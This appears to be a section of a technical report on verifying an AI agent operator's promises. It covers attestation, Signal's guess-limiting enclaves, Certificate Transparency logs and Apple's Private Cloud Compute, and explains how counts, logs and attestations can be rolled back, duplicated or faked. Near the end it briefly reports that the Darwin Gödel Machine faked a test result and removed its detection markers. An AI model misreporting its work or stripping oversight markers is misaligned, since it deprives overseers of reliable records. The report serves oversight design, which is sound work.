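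If a chip's key is known to have leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will reject the chip's reports. But a leak may go undetected, because forged signatures look exactly like real ones and a company that had extracted the key from its own server would have no reason to report it.

Verifiers can also require the machine to be in a known place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or by accepting only listed processors known to be in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence of which organisation a machine belongs to, and argues that this would also reduce the danger from diversion and relaying. This evidence helps only if the organisation is independent of the party being checked. The example company's statement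 that its server is in its own secure room would add nothing, but a cloud provider's statement would at least involve a second party with a reputation to protect.

A client could also require matching evidence from two machines with processors from different makers, though this is more expensive. Mior forged reports only on AMD, and DDRop only on Intel TDX, so a flaw in one maker's design would not be enough to deceive the client. To enforce a rate limit, both machines would have to approve each request, because a second machine that only ran the same gateway could not stop the first from sending too many. Using two makers also helps little if both machines are in the company's own server room, where its staff can open either one.

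## Signal's PIN guess limit: attesting a rate limit

The messaging app Signal uses attestation to show its users that its servers limit PIN guesses. Its Secure Value Recovery service (SVR) lets people who have lost their phones recover stored data with a short PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone who could guess without limit would soon find it. Someone limited to ten guesses has a one in a thousand chance of finding a randomly chosen PIN. Users therefore need to know that the service stops accepting guesses after a few attempts, even when the person guessing works for Signal. The example agent's clients need similar evidence about the limit of 100 requests an hour.

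### How the service counts guesses

Signal announced the service in 2019 and has since built two more versions. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe the third, SVR3. A phone deals with each enclave as follows:

1. The phone logs in, using a code sent by text message if the user has lost the old device. This keeps strangers from using up someone else's guesses.
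2. The phone opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and checks the attestation report. The app contains the measurements it will accept, and it disconnects if the report shows any others.
3. The phone sends the PIN in disguised form. The enclave combines it with a secret key that it holds for this user and returns the result, without learning the PIN or whether it was right. The phone needs this result to recover the user's data.
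4. The enclave adds one to the user's count before it replies. When the guesses run out, it deletes the secret key, and nobody can recover the data from the service again.

Because the enclave can't tell right guesses from wrong ones, it counts both. The user's phone can renew the allowance.

Signal both runs the servers and chooses the reference values, but the enclave's code is public. According to Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3*, anyone can rebuild the Intel SGX version and compare its hash with the one in the app. The images for AMD's SEV-SNP don't rebuild identically, so Signal published each image in full for people to inspect. Users still have to trust the app to perform the check, and Connell and colleagues rely on public scrutiny of the app's source code for that.

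### How a count can go backwards

These checks cover the enclave's code but not its stored count, which the operator may be able to replace.

An encrypted file on disk would not be a safe place for the count, as jlund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, explains on Signal's blog. The operator couldn't read or edit the file but could put back an old copy of it. With a limit of ten guesses, the numbers would be:

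| Event | Count in the file | Guesses actually made |
|---|---|---|
| The operator copies the disk | 0 | 0 |
| Someone makes ten guesses | 10 | 10 |
| The operator restores the copy | 0 | 10 |
| Someone makes ten more guesses | 10 | 20 |

The old file decrypts correctly because the enclave wrote it. If the example company's gateway stored its count this way, restoring an old file once would let the agent send 200 requests in an hour instead of 100.

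An operator can get around a limit without any rollback by running extra copies of the enclave. jlund considers an operator who starts 1,000 replicas and isolates them, so that guesses made on one don't count toward the limit on another. With ten guesses on each, the operator gets 10,000, enough to try every four-digit PIN. If the example company runs five copies of its gateway and each allows 100 requests an hour, together they allow 500. All five would produce genuine reports with the same measurement, and a client who checks one copy would not find out about the other four.

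### Replicas that have to agree

Signal keeps the count only in the enclave's encrypted memory, so there is no file to restore. But a power failure would then erase everyone's data, so several enclaves hold the same records. They keep these copies consistent with Raft, a protocol in which one server leads and a change takes effect only after a majority has accepted it.

With seven servers, a majority is four, and any two groups of four share at least one server. If one group of four records a guess, any other group of four includes a server that recorded it. Three isolated servers are too few to approve a guess.

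This reasoning fails if a server can lose its record of a guess. Someone with physical access might be able to return part of a server's memory to an earlier state, and DDRop later showed that equipment for making memory out of date can be cheap. If this happens to the only server the two groups share, the guess is no longer counted.

Connell and colleagues therefore changed Raft to require more than a majority. Let $m$ be the number of servers and $s$ the number that an attacker may roll back at the same time. A change then needs the agreement of

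$q = \left\lfloor \dfrac{m+s}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$

servers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal's production settings were $m = 7$ and $s = 2$, which gives $q = 5$. Two groups of five out of seven share at least three servers. At most two of those can have forgotten the guess, so at least one remembers it. The drawback is that the cluster stops working after three servers fail, whereas ordinary Raft would keep going with the remaining four.

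The modified protocol also chains the log entries with hashes, so the other servers reject a proposal from a leader whose log has lost entries. Before the cluster acts on an entry, five servers must also promise never to delete it. Connell and colleagues proved that with these changes, a server that has applied an entry will never apply a different one in its place, as long as at most $s$ servers are rolled back.

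Connell and colleagues' implementation also assumes that an attacker can replace memory only a whole page at a time. Some newer enclaves encrypt memory in 16-byte units, which could let an attacker mix old and new data within a page. They describe a remedy and estimate that it would add at most 36.6 milliseconds to a request, but they had not built it into the system they tested.

Signal could still start a second, separate cluster, but this would not provide extra guesses because the new cluster would not hold any user's secret key. A server can get the existing records only by joining the cluster that has them, after attestation confirms that it runs the same code.

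### Monotonic counters

A monotonic counter is a number that can only go up, usually because the hardware prevents anyone from lowering it. An enclave can use one to detect an old file. Suppose the counter reads 42 when the enclave saves its state, and the enclave writes 42 into the file. At the next save, the counter and the new file both read 43. If the operator then restores the older file, the enclave detects that the file reads 42 while the counter reads 43, and stops.

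Connell and colleagues discuss several related systems for protecting state. Memoir and Ariadne keep a small amount of data in memory that survives power loss, but each protects only one machine, so the service is lost if that machine fails permanently. In ROTE, several enclaves maintain a counter together. Nimble keeps a ledger that enclaves can use to check whether data in outside storage is current, though its designers did not consider physical rollback of the enclaves' own memory.

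Hardware counters were not a good fit for Signal. TPMs can limit how quickly software updates their counters, and after consulting Intel, Connell and colleagues knew of no efficient secure counter on newer enclaves. Speed may matter less for the example agent, which sends at most one request every 36 seconds on average. But a counter doesn't prevent duplicate gateways, so five gateways, each with its own counter, would still allow 500 requests.

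### Three makers and three clouds

If someone breaks one kind of enclave hardware, every replica that runs on it can fail. SVR3 therefore uses three clusters, which run on Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's and Nitro in Amazon's. The phone splits the user's secret among them and needs a response from all three to reconstruct it. The clusters never communicate, so each keeps its own count of PIN guesses.

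Separate counts can add up to more than the intended limit. If $n$ clusters each give at most $u$ answers, and each guess needs $k$ answers, the number of possible guesses is

$\left\lfloor \dfrac{n \times u}{k} \right\rfloor$

Each of Signal's three clusters gives at most ten answers, and each PIN guess needs an answer from all three, so an attacker gets at most ten guesses. If any two answers were enough, the same limits would allow 15. The limit of ten holds even if an attacker controls two of the clusters, as long as the third is sound. If an attacker controls all three, only the PIN protects the data, and a computer can try every four-digit PIN quickly.

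Connell and colleagues measured the design on a test system for 10 million users. It had five servers in each cloud and cost $2,110 a month, or about a quarter of a cent per user per year. Storing a secret took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one took almost as long. Waiting for the servers accounted for 69% of the delay, and checking attestation for 30%.

A company that copied this arrangement for a single agent could not split the cost among millions of users, though it could use fewer servers. Its gateway would also have to wait for the replicas to agree before each request, but at 100 requests an hour, a delay of a third of a second would hardly matter.

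The design assumes that nobody can break all three kinds of enclave before Signal notices the first break and replaces the affected servers. Users may be unable to recover their data, because recovery needs all three clusters and Signal can always switch the servers off. Signal accepts this risk, since it would rather lose all the stored secrets than leak any of them.

### Signal's return to a single maker

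Signal has since abandoned the three-maker design. Signal's *Releases* shows that in 2024 the company added support for the production SVR3 enclaves to libsignal, the software library its apps use. Connell and colleagues reported that year that part of the system had reached millions of users. On 31 January 2025, Signal removed a field for SVR3 credentials from its server code. By 12 March, the notes for a new version of libsignal included the line "Completely remove SVR3 support", according to the *Releases* page of Beeper, a messaging company that adapts the library. Signal gave no reason in those notes.

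Signal's current PIN service, SVR2, replaced the 2019 version, which Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)* describes as retired. Beeper lists an update to SVR2's production enclave in early 2026. SVR2 uses the modified Raft protocol, and the security firm NCC Group has audited its deployment. But it runs only on Intel SGX, so other makers' hardware no longer limits the damage from a break such as TEE.fail. Wombatech quotes a statement in which Signal assured users that with SGX the encryption keys never leave the processor, an assurance that now depends on Intel's hardware alone for the PIN service.

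Signal message backups are unlocked with a 64-character recovery key that the user's device generates, not with the PIN (jimio, 2025, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups*). This key is too long to guess, so nobody has to count guesses. *A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End-Encrypted Key Retrieval in Backup Protocols* (Funke and Gellert, 2026) finds that schemes based on short secrets chosen by users can be much weaker against large-scale attackers than simple recovery codes. The example agent's clients still need their requests counted, because the company promised them a maximum number.

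### Where to count the agent's requests

Clients can't rely much on a count that the agent keeps, because the agent can edit it or accidentally reset it when it restarts after changing its own code.

An attested gateway keeps the count out of the agent's reach, but the company might still roll the count back or run a duplicate gateway. An hourly limit is easier to protect against rollback than Signal's limit on guesses, because each request stops counting after an hour. The gateway could keep its count in enclave memory and refuse every request for the first hour after a restart, so that any requests lost from the count would no longer matter when it starts accepting new ones. This rule would need a clock that the company can't move forward, and it would not help against someone who can tamper with the server's memory.

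Duplicates are a bigger problem for the gateway than for Signal, because a second gateway can send requests just as the first can, while Signal's spare clusters are useless without the users' secrets. The outside service could prevent this by accepting only requests signed with a key that the first gateway created and never releases. It would then reject a second gateway's requests unless the company registered another key for it.

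The company would need to take similar care with updates. Signal's enclaves share records only with enclaves that have the same measurement, so each new version starts empty and users' phones move their secrets across. The old and new services run side by side for about 90 days while people update the app. If two versions of the gateway overlapped like this, each with its own count, they could allow 200 requests an hour. Clients would want evidence that the old version's key had stopped working before the new one started.

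The outside service that receives the requests can also count them itself and enforce a limit without attestation. The company can't reset the count by restoring an old copy of the service's database. Connell and colleagues point out that Signal's own login server can limit outsiders but not Signal itself. Here the company is the outsider, so the service can use an ordinary counter to hold each of the company's accounts to 100 requests an hour.

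But the service can count only the requests that reach it. If the company promised at most 100 requests an hour in total and its agent sent 100 to each of five services, each service's count would still be within the limit. The company could also split its requests among several accounts with one service. A gateway would count the requests to all five services, but not those from an agent with another route to the internet or from a second agent on a different server. Neither count limits how much data each request carries, so that needs a separate cap. To check the company's total, clients would have to know which services its agents use and persuade each service to disclose its count for all the company's accounts.

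## Certificate Transparency: what an append-only log can and cannot show

The company's third promise is an honest audit record, which is a growing list of entries. Clients want to know that nobody has altered or removed earlier ones. A system called Certificate Transparency has for years given website owners similar assurance about a list of the certificates used to authenticate websites.

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking who controls the address. A browser accepts certificates for any address from any authority it trusts, so one careless or compromised authority can endanger every website.

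### Why the web adopted public logs

In June 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and over the following weeks issued certificates in other organisations' names. DigiNotar revoked some of them but kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). It admitted the breach only after someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, got a certificate warning and posted about it on a forum. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that attackers had used a false google.com certificate for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

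Nobody could say how many false certificates existed. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* gives a non-exhaustive list of 531, and Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* quotes investigators warning that there might be others. The only safe response was to block every certificate DigiNotar had ever issued, and the company went bankrupt.

The breach motivated Certificate Transparency, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where the owner of an address can look for certificates they never requested. This doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it makes the certificate much harder to hide.

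### A Merkle tree of eight entries

A log's operator could publish one hash of the whole list after each addition, but anyone who wanted to check a single entry would then have to download everything. Logs use a Merkle tree instead, the same structure that dm-verity uses to check blocks of a disk. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it precisely. For a log with eight entries $d_1$ to $d_8$, the operator first hashes each entry:

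$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, d_i)$

The operator then hashes these results in pairs, hashes the pairs in pairs, and finally gets a single root hash $r$:

$p_1 = H(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \quad p_2 = H(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \quad p_3 = H(1 \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_6), \quad p_4 = H(1 \,\|\, h_7 \,\|\, h_8)$

$q_1 = H(1 \,\|\, p_1 \,\|\, p_2), \quad q_2 = H(1 \,\|\, p_3 \,\|\, p_4)$

$r = H(1 \,\|\, q_1 \,\|\, q_2)$

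The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish the two kinds of input, so nobody can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose someone has the third entry and the root. The operator sends three hashes, $h_4$, $p_1$ and $q_2$, and the checker works upwards:

1. Hash the entry to get $h_3$.
2. Combine $h_3$ with $h_4$ to get $p_2$.
3. Combine $p_1$ with $p_2$ to get $q_1$.
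4. Combine $q_1$ with $q_2$ and compare the result with $r$.

If the entry were not in the tree, the operator would have to find hashes that still lead to $r$, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

A **consistency proof** shows that a later tree contains every entry in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. When the log had four entries, its root was $q_1$. To prove that the tree of eight extends the tree of four, the operator sends one hash, $q_2$. The checker, which already has $q_1$, combines it with $q_2$ and compares the result with $r$. If the operator had since altered the second entry, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to $q_1$, and the proof would fail.

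Growing from four entries to eight is especially easy to check because the old tree is half of the new one. Growing from three entries to eight takes four hashes ($h_3$, $h_4$, $p_1$ and $q_2$) because the checker has to rebuild the old root as well as the new one.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. With hashes of 32 bytes, the sizes are:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size |
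|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| About a thousand | 10 | 320 bytes |
| About a million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| About a billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than this. Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism works for any kind of data, and Apple uses a public log for the software on some of its AI servers.

### Signed tree heads and promises to include

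All these checks depend on having the right root, so the operator regularly signs a tree head, a short statement of the time, the number of entries and the root hash. The signature prevents the operator from later denying that it issued the tree head. Anyone who holds two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots has proof that something went wrong.

Adding an entry to a large tree takes time, so in the original design the log operator immediately gives the certificate authority a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed period, normally 24 hours. The authority attaches promises from several logs to the certificate, and many browsers reject a certificate that lacks them.

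This leaves a gap during which someone can use a false certificate before it is open to inspection. The operator may also serve a tree head as old as the period it promised, so Laurie and colleagues put the longest gap at twice that period, or two days.

Browsers normally check only the log operator's promise to include a certificate, so someone else has to check whether the operator kept it. To fetch an inclusion proof, a browser would have to tell the operator which site its user was visiting, which Laurie and colleagues consider a significant privacy concern.

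### Monitors

A monitor is a program that downloads every new entry in a log. It recomputes the root from the entries and compares it with the signed tree head, which exposes any mismatch between what the operator signed and what it serves. Many monitors also search the entries for particular domain names and alert the owners when a new certificate appears.

Google runs its own monitor for the logs that Chrome accepts. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes continual checks that the logs are available, include the certificates they should and have consistent trees. Chrome's security engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. Chrome can drop operators from its list if their logs fail, and certificate authorities then stop using those logs. The agent company would need to face some comparable penalty, since a client gains little from detecting a bad audit log without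 one.

### Different logs for different people

An operator can defeat all the checks described so far by keeping two trees, one with a false certificate and the other with a harmless one in its place. The operator shows the first tree to the people it wants to deceive and the second to monitors. Both trees are append-only, and every proof from either is valid. Laurie and colleagues say that this attack, called a split view, is why people must treat each log as a trusted third party.

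The two groups could expose the deception by comparing tree heads in a way the operator can't block. Conflicting tree heads have appeared by accident. Slides from Transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, list a 2016 case in which an operator reused a log's key for a test log and a 2020 case in which an operator connected a test log to a production system.

A witness does the comparison in advance. It remembers the last tree head it signed for a log, and adds its signature to a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Anyone using the log can then insist on signatures from, say, $N$ of $M$ known witnesses. If two conflicting tree heads both have $N$ signatures, then at least

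$2N - M$

witnesses must have signed both. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of ten signatures, the operator would need the help of at least five dishonest witnesses. This is the same overlap that protects Signal's count of PIN guesses.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes ArmoredWitnesses, 15 small devices run by custodians around the world. They are less independent than their number suggests, because one team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network. Other witnesses are still being tested. On its Transparency.dev page, TrustFabric offers some for development and staging and says it is preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists a testing witness and a staging witness, but its production witness has no launch date. IPng has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs, so a lack of capacity is unlikely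 to stop an agent's operator from having its log witnessed.

Witnesses can serve so many different logs because they don't read the entries. They would sign the tree head of a log that contained false entries, as long as no existing entry had been changed or removed.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to protect certificates against quantum computers, using Merkle Tree Certificates. DeBlasio, who works on Chrome, outlined the plans in April in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like in Chrome!* (2026). Under these plans, each authority will run a log of its own certificates, and Chrome will require one signature from the authority and another from a mirror of the log run by a different organisation. DeBlasio stressed that the details could change, and gave early 2027 for the full launch of the next phase.

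Like these authorities, the example company would both produce the entries and run the log. Valsorda explains that transparency logs outside the web's certificate system often work this way, and that they compensate by having users check real inclusion proofs and by protecting more strongly against split views.

### Static logs

The original logs have become expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the yearly cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures. Each log was a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and people who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it. When operators limited download speeds to prevent this, monitors took longer to find false certificates.

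Filippo Valsorda proposed a replacement in 2023. A static log stores its tree as ordinary files, each with 256 hashes or certificates. The operator can keep the files on cheap storage, and anyone can copy them without making the operator compute anything. The log also removes the delay between promise and inclusion. It holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree in a batch, and only then returns a receipt, which can state the entry's position.

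Chrome began accepting static logs in March 2025, but still required each certificate to have a promise from at least one log of the old type. By November, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) had reported rapid adoption and proposed dropping that requirement. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only static logs as currently in operation. Let's Encrypt began to favour static logs for its own certificates on 27 March 2026, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, though most other large authorities still relied mainly on logs from Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

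The static design would suit an agent's audit record because the gateway could wait for the receipt before allowing a tool call.

### Logs that failed

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The root hash the monitor computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Andrew Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash in the tree differed from the correct hash by a single bit.

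Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021, agwa.name) quotes DigiCert's explanation that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the tree head was signed. Ayer thought a hardware fault or a cosmic ray was the likely cause. DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have needed a certificate that matched the wrong hash, and a corrected tree head would have contradicted the one it had already signed. It made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

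The failure did not harm web users, and neither had seven earlier log failures. Certificates carried promises from two to five logs, depending on how long they were valid, and browsers needed only one of those logs to still be in good standing. An agent company with a single audit log would have no other log to fall back on. If a bit flipped in that log, clients would see the same mismatch that tampering would cause, and would have to decide whether to believe the company's explanation.

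More often, operators have failed to include certificates they promised to log. In March 2025, two DigiCert logs, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1, had availability problems that lasted more than a week. Even after the errors subsided, Chrome's checks kept finding certificates that had valid promises but were missing from the logs. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced that Chrome would retire both on 14 April. Another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, followed in July after what *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) called unrecoverable errors.

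Static logs avoid the broken promises but can still hold bad data. IPng retired one on 8 September 2025, about two weeks after starting its series, because a software bug had put incorrect data in two of the tree's entries (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*).

In August 2025, Cloudflare's static logs mistakenly stored some certificates without the complete chain of certificates linking them to a trusted authority. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, called this recoverable because the tree's hashes did not cover the field for the chain, so Cloudflare could rewrite the stored files. The repair was honest and Cloudflare announced it publicly, but it was possible because the tree protects only what goes into the hashes. If the agent company hashed only the name of each tool call and stored the call's output alongside, it could change the output later and every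 proof would still pass.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up web addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in public logs, yet Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first.

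Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong address by mistake. It had revoked several of them within minutes, but three remained valid until 4 September 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. The risk was limited because Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did.

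The long silence is surprising because Cloudflare operates logs and also runs a monitor that alerts its customers to certificates like these. Cloudflare admits that its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, that its filtering was too crude for the huge number of certificates it handles, and that it had left alerts off for some of its domains because it had so many. Someone finally posted about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September. Two people then reported them through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, but staff misjudged both reports. The company began to respond only after a message to a public mailing list on 3 September.

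Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most DNS clients don't, so those clients would have accepted these certificates even if Fina hadn't logged them.

### From certificates to an agent's audit record

Suppose the company's gateway adds every tool call to an append-only log, and several independent witnesses sign the tree heads. If the company later deletes an entry, a client with an earlier tree head that covers the entry can detect the deletion, because the company cannot produce a valid consistency proof. The log provides good evidence that the record is unaltered, but only from the moment a tree head leaves the company's control. If the company publishes one tree head a day, it can rewrite that day's entries until it publishes the tree head.

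The client also wants the record to be complete, but the tree contains no trace of a call that nobody submitted. Web browsers address this by refusing certificates that come without a log's promise to include them, which gives website owners a strong reason to have theirs logged. Gaps remain where nobody refuses unlogged certificates. DigiCert (2026), for example, announced that it would start logging all its public certificates, including those for testing, on 1 June 2026, in response to a Chrome policy. The agent's outside services could likewise reject any request without proof that it had been logged. But a command that deletes a file on the company's own server never reaches an outside service. For such commands, clients would need evidence that the agent can act only through the gateway, and that the gateway logs each call before allowing it.

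An append-only log can be complete and still contain false statements. Fina's certificates named an invented organisation, "TEST D.D.", and an address that Fina had no right to certify, and the logs preserved both exactly. The logs did at least prove that Fina had signed the certificates, because on the web the log entry is the certificate itself or a near copy. An entry about a tool call, however, only describes something that happened elsewhere, and whoever writes it can get it wrong. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's model reported a successful test run that never happened, an append-only log would have kept the false report permanently.

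Website owners can recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they ordered. Few outsiders know as much about an agent's tool calls. A service can compare the log with its own record of requests received, and a client may know roughly what its job required, but nobody outside the company has an independent list of the files the agent edited on the company's server.

Someone also has to read the entries, and an agent that works at its limit sends 72,000 requests in 30 days. Certificate logs are public, but the agent's log may contain several clients' confidential data, so the company is unlikely to publish it in full. It could publish the tree heads and give each client only the entries for that client's work, with inclusion proofs. But an edit to the company's policy folder isn't part of any client's work, so no client would receive that entry. The company would have to give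 an independent auditor access to the whole log, and the auditor would need better filters than Cloudflare had.

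## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: attestation tied to a public log of software

A log of software releases is easier to check than a log of tool calls, because anyone with a copy of the software can hash it and compare the result with the log entry. Apple keeps such a log for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it announced on 10 June 2024. PCC servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac.

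Apple's servers have to read a request to answer it, so Apple can't use end-to-end encryption to hide requests from them. Apple promises that the servers use each request only to answer it and then delete it, and that its staff never see the request. To let users check what is running, Apple publishes measurements of all the server software in an append-only log, and each server attests to the software it runs. A user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

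### One request, from phone to server

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email. This is one of the tasks that Apple's devices send to PCC, as Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found by taking apart the software on the devices. Their account and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service, give the following sequence:

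1. The phone obtains a long-lived token that shows it may use the service, and exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple can later check that a token is valid without recognising which user received it.
2. A load balancer suggests a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, because the phone connects through a relay that another company runs and that hides the phone's internet address.
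3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and confirms that the attested measurements belong to a release in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can decrypt it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Because of the encryption in step 4, a server that has not passed the checks cannot read the request, even if Apple's load balancer sends it there. This should also prevent the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues found in attested TLS, provided the decryption key never leaves the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips.

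Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the phone's decision as a formula. For a server program $B$ with measurement $m(B)$, and a log $\mathcal{L}$, the phone accepts the server if

$A(B) = \text{VerifyAttestation}(m(B)) \land m(B) \in \mathcal{L}$

is true, which requires both a valid attestation and an entry in the log. If the phone relied on attestation alone and took its reference values privately from Apple, Apple could build a special version that recorded one person's requests, and a server could attest to it quite truthfully. If the phone relied on the log alone, it would know what Apple had published but not what the server was running. With both, Apple would have to enter the special version in a public log, where researchers could find it.

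Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, also matches server programs to a transparency log, a part of the system that NCC Group (2025) reviewed.

PCC servers also check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to an entry in the table of contents of Apple's PCC security guide. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the table of contents in August 2026. A phone therefore may not check every server that handles its data. In that case, the user depends on the first server to reject any other server whose software isn't in the log.

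### What researchers can inspect

Apple publishes the software behind each log entry within 90 days, or sooner if related software updates come out first. A release logged on 1 March might therefore handle requests until 30 May before any outsider examined it. Apple could not publish a cleaner version in its place, because the hash would not match the one in the log.

Since October 2024, anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to run the server software in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, a virtual machine with a few modifications. Researchers can use the environment to start, change and debug any release, send it requests, and check that the log is consistent. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company also released source code for certain key components and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

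Most of the software is available only as compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. Dittmar and colleagues add that outsiders cannot rebuild these programs from source and get the same hashes, which is possible with Signal's Intel enclave. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the source code Apple shows them is the code its servers run.

Dittmar and colleagues also tested the live service by altering the tokens on their own devices. In the published source code, a server checks the signature on the long-lived token. But the live servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, so the check appeared to be inactive. Reading the source code would not have revealed this.

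The one-time tokens also worked between two and five times each. Apple limits how many it issues, but a device with 20 tokens could make 40 to 100 requests. Neither fault let strangers into the service, since every request still needed a valid one-time token. But a company that promised at most 100 requests an hour, and enforced the limit by issuing 100 tokens, could break its promise in the same way without changing its software.

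### Hardware that users cannot inspect

The phone accepts a server's attestation because a certificate links the signing key to a genuine PCC server. If someone obtained a certificate for a key kept outside such a server, they could sign a report naming any release in the log. The log would look normal, because it lists software and the fault would be in the hardware records. Users therefore have to trust the process by which servers get certificates.

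Apple photographs the server's components at high resolution during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors them. The server gets its certificate only after these checks.

Apple commissions an independent auditor to examine how it provisions the servers, continues to verify them and protects the information inside them. Each quarterly report covers the previous 12 months, and the earliest one that Apple lists covers the year to July 2025. Unlike a hash, the audits provide evidence about people and procedures. But Apple chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor expresses no opinion about Apple's AI services.

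Apple also assumes that a sophisticated attacker may get physical access to a server, whereas AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks on their enclaves. Apple tries to make large-scale hardware attacks expensive and likely to be discovered, and to prevent small-scale ones from targeting a particular person. Because the load balancer cannot tell users apart and only a few servers can decrypt each request, someone who broke into one server would see a small share of the traffic and could not choose whose. The example company could not copy this defence with a single server and a handful of clients.

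In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks. The new servers use Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, at least two roots of trust from independent vendors support the software attestation.

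Three months later, the DDRop researchers forged a measurement on Intel TDX, so the second root of trust is a sensible precaution. Apple did not say in the announcement which measurements each root covers, so it is unclear whether the second would expose a forgery of the first. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer, so early users had fewer of them.

### No new software while the server runs

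PCC servers cannot load additional software while they run. Each server can run only the programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it until the server restarts. The server also does not allow new machine code to be generated in memory and run, and Apple left out the remote shell that administrators normally use to repair a server.

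A measurement taken at start-up can therefore still describe the server's code weeks later, unless an attacker gets around the rule. In October 2024, Apple offered a reward of up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation did not cover.

Apple's rule forbids running code that no one approved in advance, which an agent that rewrites itself needs to do. A server that followed the rule would have blocked the Darwin Gödel Machine's new editing tool. The agent's operator would have had to build a new release, add it to the log and restart the server. This is practical for monthly updates, but Apple allows itself 90 days to publish a release, and an agent that rewrote itself four times a day would produce 360 versions in that time.

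The example company could relax the rule and let the agent run any version whose hash was already in a public log. This would have some value because the company could not secretly give one client a different version, or later deny having run a version that had caused harm. If it logged the code as well as the hash, an investigator could compare each version with the one before. Such a log would have kept a permanent public record of the Darwin Gödel Machine removing its detection markers, rather than leaving the only record in an archive that its researchers controlled.

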